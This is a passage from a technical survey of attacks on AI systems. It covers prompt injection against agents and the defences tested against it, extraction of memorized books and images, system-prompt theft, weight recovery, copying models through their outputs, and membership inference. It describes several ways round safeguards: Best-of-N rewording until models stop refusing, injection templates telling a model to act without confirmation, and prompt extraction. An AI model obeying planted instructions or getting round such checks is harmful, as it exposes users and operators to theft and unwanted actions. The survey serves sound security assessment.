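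In GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a source-code comment could let an attacker run programs on the developer's machine (CVE-2025-53773). Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 named incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none combined more than three of their six classes. The main trick was often the delivery, such as a comment hidden from people viewing the page. A realistic test should use the product's real email, web and file readers, because pasting the attack into a chat window would skip the delivery.

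### What current models resist

AgentDojo (629 test cases) and InjecAgent (1,054) both supply fixed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that such attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Newer tests let the attacker adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite AgentDojo's injections over six rounds. The attacker gets only each version's success rate across several user requests, with no information about which defence is running.

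| Test | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, three sets of tasks | AutoDojo, six rounds | GPT-5.4-mini 8.7%, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 16.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues' competition, old attacks replayed | People attacking 2025 models | GPT-5.6 0%, recent Gemini models below 1% |
| The same kind of scenario, new attacks | GPT-Red, adapting to each reply | GPT-5.6 below 4% of attempts |
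| Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios | 16 cooperating agents, up to 320 tries | Gemini 4 Argon 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 90%, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 99% |

The rows measure attack success differently. GPT-5.6's figure of below 4% is an average over attempts, while Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any attempt works. These measures can give very different results. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, but attackers still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

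Kurakin and colleagues also gave attacks harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutoring session record a blood-pressure reading. This tests whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. Because of this, and because the team had switched off the protections outside the model, the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon is not the share of thefts that would succeed. The study didn't test any Claude or GPT models.

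But the main test may understate what a patient attacker can do, because its attacking agents started from a fixed set of strategies that had worked on an older model, whereas real attackers learn from one target to the next. When Argon, acting as the attacker, could add new strategies as it succeeded, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks through 150 tries in only 5% of scenarios, down from 34% with the fixed set.

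### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on the same AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the attack success rates. GPT-4o-mini is old, but its weakness makes each defence's effect easier to see.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | Adaptive attack |
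|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| Marking untrusted text (spotlighting) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| Detector: PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
| Detector: PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Detector: ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
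| Cleaning by a language model: DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Permission limits: Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| Planned actions plus a judge: DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Separate planning and reading: CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Tracing values to their source: ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

Small differences mean little, since one task is worth almost two percentage points. The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo had to write a new attack and couldn't reuse the original. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

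**Detectors** look for text that resembles an instruction. One detector, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. It also cut completed tasks by about a third, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

Injections are especially hard to detect when the user's request is vague. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", an attacker can write the injection as an ordinary item on the list. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of vague cases and 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything. The first figure is rough because there were only 24 vague cases, but undefended models showed the same pattern. Tests should include requests that leave the agent to decide what to do.

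**Training models to rank instructions** is meant to make the models themselves ignore planted text. Wallace and colleagues train an attacker and several defenders together. The attacker edits one tool result or a few unprotected files, and earns a reward if the defender obeys the planted instruction. The defender earns a reward for resisting the instruction while still finishing the user's task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could succeed by doing nothing.

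OpenAI then used the output of the attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. In chat tests, the model resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate its own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On attacks, datasets and domains that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%. The training clearly generalises, but GPT-Red's low success rates are partly a result of training the model against it.

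Training a model to resist these attacks seems to have little effect on how many tasks it completes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that hardening Gemini 2.5 did not significantly affect its normal work. But the hardening was only partly successful. According to SecurityWeek, a tree-search attack in an email scenario still succeeded 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0.

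**Permission limits** restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. Progent derives a list of allowed tool calls from the user's request and updates it as the work proceeds. Progent held up well in a second study, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single hand-made design, so this is weaker evidence than a long search for successful attacks would give.

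Permission limits reduce task completion by widely varying amounts. In the table above, Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion by only 3.5 points. In the second study, which used a weaker open-weight model, task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a workplace chat setting, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Ma and colleagues also tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where it cut GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. It is hard to list the allowed actions in advance when the user's request doesn't determine them.

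CaMeL goes further by **separating trusted planning from untrusted reading**. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another reads the documents but can't call any tools. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks its origin before every action. In the meeting-notes example, the plan would be to open the notes, summarise them and email the team. That plan is written before either model reads the notes, so the planted sentence can't add a calendar entry.

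The sentence could still make the summary wrong, because a model has to read the notes to write the summary. CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. ROPE is less rigid. It blocks a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, unless the value traces back to the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. Some of AutoDojo's team also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

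**Human confirmation**, one of Gemini's layers of defense, means that the user approves an action before it happens. The program that runs the tools should request this approval, because some attack templates in PIAtlas tell the model to proceed without confirmation, which would defeat a safeguard that relies on the model to ask.

Ma and colleagues' ten defences don't include asking the user to confirm actions. The number of completed tasks wouldn't fully measure the drawbacks of confirmation, because a user who approves everything completes every task without stopping any attacks. A tester should count how many approval requests a normal job produces, and how often people approve a planted action mixed in among the real ones.

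### Stricter design or better-trained models

The argument for design-level limits is that attackers can keep searching after a developer has finished training the model, and the attacks they find often work on other models too. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the few attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. A permission limit doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the attacker's wording. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that prompt injection can't be fully solved and should be contained instead.

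Strict limits on an agent's actions work worst on jobs where the user doesn't want to specify every step, which are the jobs people use agents for. They also do little for an agent whose only output is advice. Better models resist attacks more often. Under the same attack, resistance rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon is also more capable in general, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from security training. On GPT-5.4-mini, reminding the model of the user's request worked about as well as CaMeL against AutoDojo and didn't reduce the number of completed tasks.

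An agent that can spend money, delete files or send private data should therefore have limits on those actions even if its model scores well. Developers can rely more on training where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. A good score can become outdated, because attackers improve along with the models they use. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that the three Flash models devised in the main comparison, but only 87% of those devised by another copy of Argon.

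## Recovering training data, weights and hidden instructions

The leaks in the previous section came from files that an agent could open. A model can also leak what it stored during training. Researchers call storing particular training items in a model's weights "memorization", and recovering those items through its outputs "extraction". Some attackers want the system's hidden instructions, its weights or a working copy of its abilities. All of these attacks are privacy compromises, and many need only query access.

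### Measuring how much text a model has memorized

To test whether a model has memorized text, testers usually take a 100-token passage known to be in the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). A match is strong evidence of memorization. If a model that had not been trained on the passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, its chance of producing all 50 would be 0.5⁵⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁵.

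The test works poorly on chatbots, because developers train them to answer messages rather than continue a text. A chatbot can fail the test and still have the passage in its weights. Exact matching is also too strict for long passages. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 will reproduce a 50-token passage 61% of the time but a 1,000-token passage only 0.004% of the time, even though it has clearly memorized the text.

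### Extracting books from four production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids both problems. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, using only the access any paying customer has. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the US.

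Phase one checks whether extraction is feasible. The program gives the model part of the book's opening and asks it to continue. The phase succeeds if one unbroken run of matching words covers at least 60% of the text the program held back. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used Best-of-N, sending up to 10,000 altered versions of the request per book.

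In phase two, the program keeps asking the model to continue until the model refuses or signals the end of the book, or the query budget runs out. The program supplies no more of the book, so any further text comes from the model.

The team then measured near-verbatim recall. A program finds the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order. It joins runs that are at most 2 words apart and drops any shorter than 20 words. Then it joins runs up to 10 words apart and drops any shorter than 100 words. The score is

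near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

Suppose a model reproduces the first 401 words of a 1,000-word story with one word changed in the middle, then paraphrases the rest except for one 60-word passage, which it copies verbatim. The 200-word runs on either side of the changed word are joined and count towards recall, but the 60-word passage is too short to count. Recall is 400/1,000, or 40%.

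For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Altered requests in phase one | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

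GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the 4.0% of the book it reproduced is about 3,200 words. It also sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, so a refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

These figures are close to a worst case. The team mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized heavily, and they reported the best run for each model and book. Even so, most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in the public domain. Because the team tuned the settings separately for each model, readers can't use the table to rank the models by risk.

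The evidence that the text came from training is strong. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and phase one failed on every model. The team also counted only passages that closely matched the book. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* kept the characters and much of the plot, so a tester judging by eye could easily have called it extraction, but it scored 0% because no passage matched closely enough.

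Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the procedure in September 2025. When the researchers checked again in December, it still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since replaced these models, so an assessor should rerun the test rather than rely on the old percentages.

### Extracting images from diffusion models

Testing for copied images requires a measure of similarity, because a slightly cropped or recoloured copy may not match the original in any pixel. Most recent studies use SSCD, a network trained to detect copies. It turns each picture into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a score of 1 means they point the same way. Researchers choose different cut-offs for calling a picture memorized, often 0.5 or 0.6, so their memorization rates aren't directly comparable.

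Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the best-known extraction attack on diffusion models in 2023. Changing the starting noise normally changes the picture a prompt produces, but a memorized prompt keeps giving the same one, so the team generated many images per caption and looked for captions whose images were nearly identical. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026), the team generated 500 images for each of Stable Diffusion's 350,000 most duplicated training examples, or 175 million images in all, and confirmed 94 extractions, about 0.03% of the examples tried.

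That attack needs captions from the training data. Sharma and Martiniani's own method, cyclic denoising, needs neither captions nor any other knowledge of the training set:

1. Start from any picture, or from pure noise.
2. Add noise up to a chosen level.
3. Have the model remove the noise completely, without a prompt.
4. Use the result as the start of the next cycle, and record how similar it is to the previous result.

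If the picture hardly changes for hundreds of cycles, even though the noise destroys most of it each time, the model is probably restoring an image it memorized. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, low noise levels led to blank or simple patterned images, intermediate levels to logos and web-page placeholders, and high levels to product photographs and furnished rooms. Some of these pictures persisted for thousands of cycles. The method also recovered images already known to be memorized from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

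All the experiments took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics card. But Sharma and Martiniani show selected examples and don't give a total to compare with the 94. They confirmed the Stable Diffusion images mainly by reverse image search, which shows that a picture is on the web but not that it was in the training set. The evidence is better for two of the rooms, which earlier researchers had traced to duplicated training images. The attacker also must be able to stop and restart the denoising partway, which a service that accepts only prompts doesn't allow.

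Cyclic denoising can also help a tester distinguish a stored picture from a general idea. The tester runs the cycles with a prompt, then continues without it. One photograph known to be memorized persisted for another 1,000 cycles in four out of five runs. A prompt for a famous album cover produced a recognisable image that never settled on the real cover and degraded within a few cycles after the prompt was removed.

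Duplicated training images are a major cause of memorization, but the design of the text encoder also matters. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) traces part of the problem in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to how its encoder pads short prompts. The encoder takes 77 tokens and fills any unused positions with copies of its end-of-text marker, whose embedding summarises the whole prompt. All the memorized prompts from earlier studies were shorter than 40 tokens, so the denoiser received that summary more than 30 times. Exact copying fell sharply in version 2.1, which uses different padding. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization, so most of what we know concerns models that are several years old.

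### Copied content and copied motion in video

A video generator can copy what a training clip looks like, how things move in it, or both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, measure these separately. For content, they compare every generated frame with every frame of the training video and keep the highest similarity:

content score = max over i, j of SSCD(generated frame i, training frame j)

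A single copied frame is therefore enough, which makes sense if the frame shows someone's face. The same formula works when the training item is a still image.

For motion, they compute optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each point moves from one frame to the next. They compare the flow in the two videos over three consecutive frame pairs and keep the best match. The comparison uses only the angle between movements, so a hand that moves left slowly matches one that moves left quickly. Copied motion can threaten privacy even if the person looks different, because people can be identified by their gait.

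Camera pans and still scenes look alike in thousands of unrelated videos, so the program has to exclude them. Excluding them raised the motion measure's agreement with human judges from an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The content measure scored 0.92.

Chen and colleagues generated videos from the captions of the 500 most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public training set. Another model, RaMViD, takes no prompts.

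| Model | Copied content | Copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD (trained on the small UCF-101 set) | 45.0% | 23.8% |

About a fifth of the videos from the two VideoCrafter models copied motion, but a test of content alone would have made the models look fairly safe. The rates are for prompts chosen to trigger copying, so ordinary use would probably produce less. But they leave out any copying from the private data that LaVie and both VideoCrafter models also trained on, because outsiders can't search it.

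Video models can also inherit memorized images from the image models they build on. ModelScope builds on Stable Diffusion, and 15.4% of the videos it generated from prompts known to trigger copying in image models contained copies of still images. A tester should therefore check a video generator against both its own training data and that of the image model it builds on.

### Does distillation remove memorized images?

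A distilled consistency model could inherit what its teacher memorized. Jiang and Zou tested this with teachers that had memorized a lot because they were trained on very few images. They distilled each teacher into a one-step student and compared teacher-student pairs with similar image quality, since poor image quality would also reduce copying. They counted an image as memorized if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6.

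| Training images | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from CIFAR-10 | 21.68% | 2.83% |
| 6,000 from CIFAR-10 | 17.65% | 0.37% |
| 7,000 from ImageNet | 30.25% | 2.65% |
| CIFAR-10, only the classes with repeated images | 74.54% | 33.51% |
| ImageNet, only the classes with repeated images | 7.35% | 0% |

Their explanation is that distillation teaches the student mostly what many images have in common. The student's training signal comes from how the network's features change between two neighbouring points on the teacher's denoising path. Jiang and Zou analysed a simplified network and calculated how strongly distillation reinforces each direction i in the space of features:

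αᵢ = aᵢ − μ²·bᵢ

Here aᵢ is how clearly the features register that direction, bᵢ is how much the teacher's denoising subtracts from it, and μ is a constant. For directions tied to individual training images, aᵢ and bᵢ are both close to zero, so the student learns little from them. In the paper's calculation, only about 1% of the positive signal went to those directions.

This is good evidence that distillation reduces memorization, but distillation doesn't guarantee privacy. Afterward, a third of the pictures in the repeated CIFAR-10 classes still counted as memorized. The student's memorization could also rise gradually during distillation, although it stayed well below the teacher's. The improvement was much smaller in a text-to-image test with Stable Diffusion v1.5, where the average similarity to training images fell from 0.361 to 0.338 and the highest fell from 0.605 to 0.577.

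The study also measured how often ordinary sampling produces copies, but a model can pass that test more easily than it can withstand an attack. A student that is a consistency model accepts partly noised images, so a tester could try cyclic denoising on it. The theory covers a two-layer network with a fixed first layer and a single small step, and it does not limit how much a real model can reveal about any one picture.

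### Stealing hidden system prompts

A system prompt may contain a company's business rules or have taken months to write. It is part of the same token sequence as the user's message, so the model can repeat, summarise or translate it. Developers can train the model to refuse to reveal the prompt and can filter replies that contain its exact wording, but a translation or paraphrase may get past that filter.

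Models also produce plausible but fake system prompts, so a tester needs a way to check whether an extracted prompt is real. The operator can compare it with the actual prompt, or put a unique code in the prompt and look for it in the replies. An outsider has to rely on whether several separate extractions agree, which Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito showed in 2023 is a good sign that the text is real.

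Developers have sometimes confirmed or published their hidden instructions. In February 2025, users got xAI's Grok 3 to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real and blamed an employee who had added it without approval. In May 2025, Anthropic published the main system prompts for Claude 4 but left out the tool instructions, which outsiders soon extracted and posted.

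Operators should assume that determined users will eventually read the system prompt. It shouldn't contain passwords, access keys or private customer data, and any rule that works only while secret needs a stronger safeguard as well.

### Recovering the prompt behind a picture

People sell prompts for image generators and show buyers a sample picture. A thief tries to work out the prompt from the sample. With x as the sample, the attacker looks for

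minimise D(G(P, z), x)

where G is the generator, P is a candidate prompt, z is the starting noise and D measures the difference between two pictures. Xinyue Shen and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2023. Their PromptStealer uses one model to describe the subject and another to recognise style terms, such as an artist's name.

The search is much easier if the attacker knows the starting noise z, because the remaining difference between the pictures then comes mostly from the prompt. In 2025, Felix Mächtle and colleagues found that common image-generation software generated this noise from one of only 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. They could recover the seed for roughly 95% of the images they studied from the sharing site CivitAI, taking about 140 minutes per image. With the seed, their method produced closer matches than earlier methods, including PromptStealer. A larger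 range of seeds would stop attackers from finding the seed this way, but it wouldn't stop prompt theft in general.

How to judge a stolen prompt depends on what the thief wants. If the thief wants to reproduce one picture, the tester should compare that picture with the one the stolen prompt produces. A buyer pays for a prompt that also works on other subjects, so the tester should also change the subject in the stolen prompt and check whether the style stays the same.

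### Recovering part of the weights

An LLM's last layer turns an internal vector v, which has d numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · v

The matrix W has one row per token and d columns. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. If d were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who collected a few of them would see that d is 2.

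For a real model, the attacker collects scores from more than d prompts and applies singular value decomposition to them. This reveals d and the product W·G, where G is an unknown d-by-d matrix, so the attacker has the last layer except for a change of coordinates.

In 2024, Carlini and another team did this to OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's service didn't return the full scores, but they could work them out because it returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower any token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

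The attack recovers only one of the model's dozens of layers, which is not enough to run a copy. Testing for it is still useful on any service that returns token probabilities. An assessor could easily overlook it, because the index of Vassilev and colleagues lists "model extraction" under predictive AI, not generative AI.

### Copying a model by training on its outputs

A competitor may not need the weights. It can send the model a large number of prompts x, collect the replies y, and train its own model, the student, to minimise

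−Σ log q(y | x)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the reply. Developers call this distillation too, but it needs only the original model's finished outputs. The copy won't necessarily keep the original's refusals, since the attacker can leave them out of the training set.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning.

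These reports come from the companies that say competitors copied them, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Logs can show that many accounts sent similar prompts, but they are weaker evidence of what the senders did with the replies. It is also hard to measure how much a copy gained from those replies. The fairest test would train the same student model with and without them and compare the results.

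Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. Limits on individual accounts would therefore have caught little, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Hiding the model's detailed reasoning gives a copier less to train on, but it also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

### What reduces extraction of training data

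Removing duplicates from the training data addresses a major cause of memorization. In Jiang and Zou's CIFAR-10 test with repeated images, the teacher model copied heavily from the classes that contained repeats and not at all from the others. But Chen and colleagues warn that duplication isn't the only cause, and that retraining a finished model on cleaned data is expensive. Developers can also miss duplicates that differ in wording or cropping.

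Other methods change how an existing model generates images. Kim and No either replace the repeated end-of-text markers used as filler with a neutral token and mask the original marker, or mask part of the filler. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread the denoiser's attention more evenly over the prompt and then strengthen the words that describe the picture. Such fixes often make the picture follow the prompt less closely, a problem this method addresses. When its images were as similar to training images as a rival method's (0.2265 for both), they matched the prompt slightly better (0.273 against 0.265). Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave these fixes out, as they can with filters.

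A service can also detect likely copying while it generates. Chen and colleagues compare the noise that the denoiser predicts with the prompt and without it:

m = ‖noise predicted with the prompt − noise predicted without it‖

A memorized prompt pulls the picture strongly towards one result, so m is unusually large. After one step, which took 0.7 seconds, m separated copied from original content fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Using all 50 steps raised the AUC to 0.98 but took 35 seconds, by which time the video was finished. Copied motion was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.81 after one step and 0.93 after all 50.

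For text, output filters can compare a reply with protected works and block long matches. Gemini's service sometimes interrupted Ahmed and colleagues with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but they found settings that avoided it. A filter that checks each reply separately is also poorly suited to stopping an attacker who collects a book a page at a time, so testers should add up the text recovered across a whole series of requests.

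### The GEMA rulings in Germany

Filters may not satisfy the law if the memorized copy in the weights is itself illegal. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the German music collecting society GEMA brought over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorization counted as reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

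Part of the evidence resembled the 50-token test. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the finding that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100%. The court also rejected OpenAI's claim to an exception for text and data mining, because a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves analysis. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court held the operator primarily responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

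Simple prompts produced the lyrics, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for text that someone extracts with thousands of jailbreak attempts. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that providers may need a mix of output filters, internal restrictions, licences and retraining. Of these, only licences and retraining deal with a copy inside the weights.

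GEMA won most of a second case in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. GEMA said Suno had stored and used six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", in a form barely distinguishable from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard about academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still holds a copy.

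Courts elsewhere have taken different views. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty, a UK court ruled that an AI model isn't an infringing copy. Two US courts found that training can be fair use within limits, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in those cases hadn't shown substantial extraction. Better extraction tests could therefore affect later cases.

Neither Munich ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case may reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The appeal was still pending when the music site laut.de reported the Suno decision in *KI-Urteil* (2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

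## Testing whether an item was in the training data

Models reproduce only a small part of their training data. For the rest, an attacker can only try to find out whether the model trained on an item the attacker already has. Researchers call this membership inference.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried to tell which records had been used to train classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services. Their data included hospital discharge records. Revealing only that a person's record was in the training set can harm that person. If a model was trained only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that the record was used also learns the diagnosis.

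### The game and the basic signal

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, state the attack as a game:

1. A referee trains a model on a dataset drawn from some population.
2. The referee tosses a coin to choose between an item from the training set (a member) and a fresh item from the same population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the item and may query the model a fixed number of times.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member" and wins if the answer is right.

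The fresh item has to come from the same population as the training data. If every member were a photograph and every non-member a cartoon, the attacker could win without querying the model.

The basic signal is the model's loss on the item. Training lowers the loss on items in the training set, so an unusually low loss suggests that the item was in it. But loss also depends on how predictable the item is, so a proverb has a low loss whether or not a particular copy of it was in the training set.

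The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the item x and some without it, and records the loss each one gives x. The score is

Λ(x) = p(target's loss | trained on x) / p(target's loss | not trained on x)

Suppose the target model's loss on a paragraph is 2.1. Reference models average 2.0 if they trained on the paragraph and 2.3 if they didn't, and the losses in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then about 4.5, which favours membership. If both groups average 0.5 on the proverb, the ratio is 1, so a low loss on it isn't evidence for or against membership.

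### Measuring success, and the base-rate problem

Most papers report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of members caught against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. The AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of the non-members.

A second measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the attack flags no more than a small share of non-members, such as 1%, and reports the share of members the attack correctly flags. The two measures can rank attacks differently. In Do and Alabi's tests on one image generator, two attacks had AUCs of 92.0% and 91.5%, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first caught 16.1% of members and the second 30.9%.

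A 1% false-positive rate can still be too high when few of the candidate items are members. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, and an attack catches 70% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 70 members but also flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 41% of the flagged items are members. Published tests usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which hides this problem, so an assessor should repeat this calculation with a realistic share of members.

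### Language models

LiRA needs many reference models, and training even one large language model is expensive. Many earlier studies therefore used weaker attacks without reference models. Some reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the attacks could succeed by recognising newer text. In controlled tests, attacks without reference models often barely beat guessing.

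Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web text, and used 128 reference models per attack. When each model made a single pass through its data, as is common in large training runs, and the training set was the size that a standard scaling law recommends, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. With a smaller training set of about 1 million examples, the attack on a model with 140 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.753 after one pass.

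Repeated passes over the training data also made members easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, one pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half of it gave 0.744. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

Even the most confident verdicts were unreliable. Of the 1,000 items with the highest scores on the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were non-members, compared with half of all candidates. The verdict on an individual item could also change when the team shuffled the training data differently.

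Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 real members among those 1,000 items. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership and extraction tests therefore measure different things, and passing one is only weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

This is good evidence that single items are hard to detect after one pass through a training set of the recommended size, because a real outsider would have fewer reference models and know less about the training. It is weaker evidence about today's largest models, which are far bigger than any in the study. The study also doesn't cover fine-tuning on a small private dataset.

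### Image diffusion models

A diffusion model's training loss is its error in predicting noise. The simplest attack adds known noise n to the candidate picture and computes

score = ‖n − predicted noise‖

Items in the training data tend to have lower scores. Later attacks compare predictions at different denoising steps or average over several noisy copies of the item. Researchers chose these scoring methods mostly by intuition and experiment.

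Do and Alabi started instead from what a perfectly trained denoiser would do with a finite training set. Given a noisy picture, it would in effect average the training pictures that could have produced it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. If the candidate is a member and the noise is small, nearly all the weight falls on the candidate itself. Let Y be a training picture drawn with those weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, its expected squared distance from the candidate x splits exactly into two parts:

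E‖Y − x‖² = ‖E[Y] − x‖² + variance of Y

Earlier attacks measure only the first part, so they can misclassify a non-member surrounded by similar training pictures. Suppose the training set is the numbers −1 and 1, and the candidate is 0. The average of the two training numbers is 0, so the first part is zero, as it would be for a member. Their variance is 1, which shows that the candidate is a non-member.

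DIME estimates the first part from the size of the predicted noise, and the second from how the prediction changes when the attacker makes small random changes to the input. The table shows the share of members correctly identified at a 1% false positive rate.

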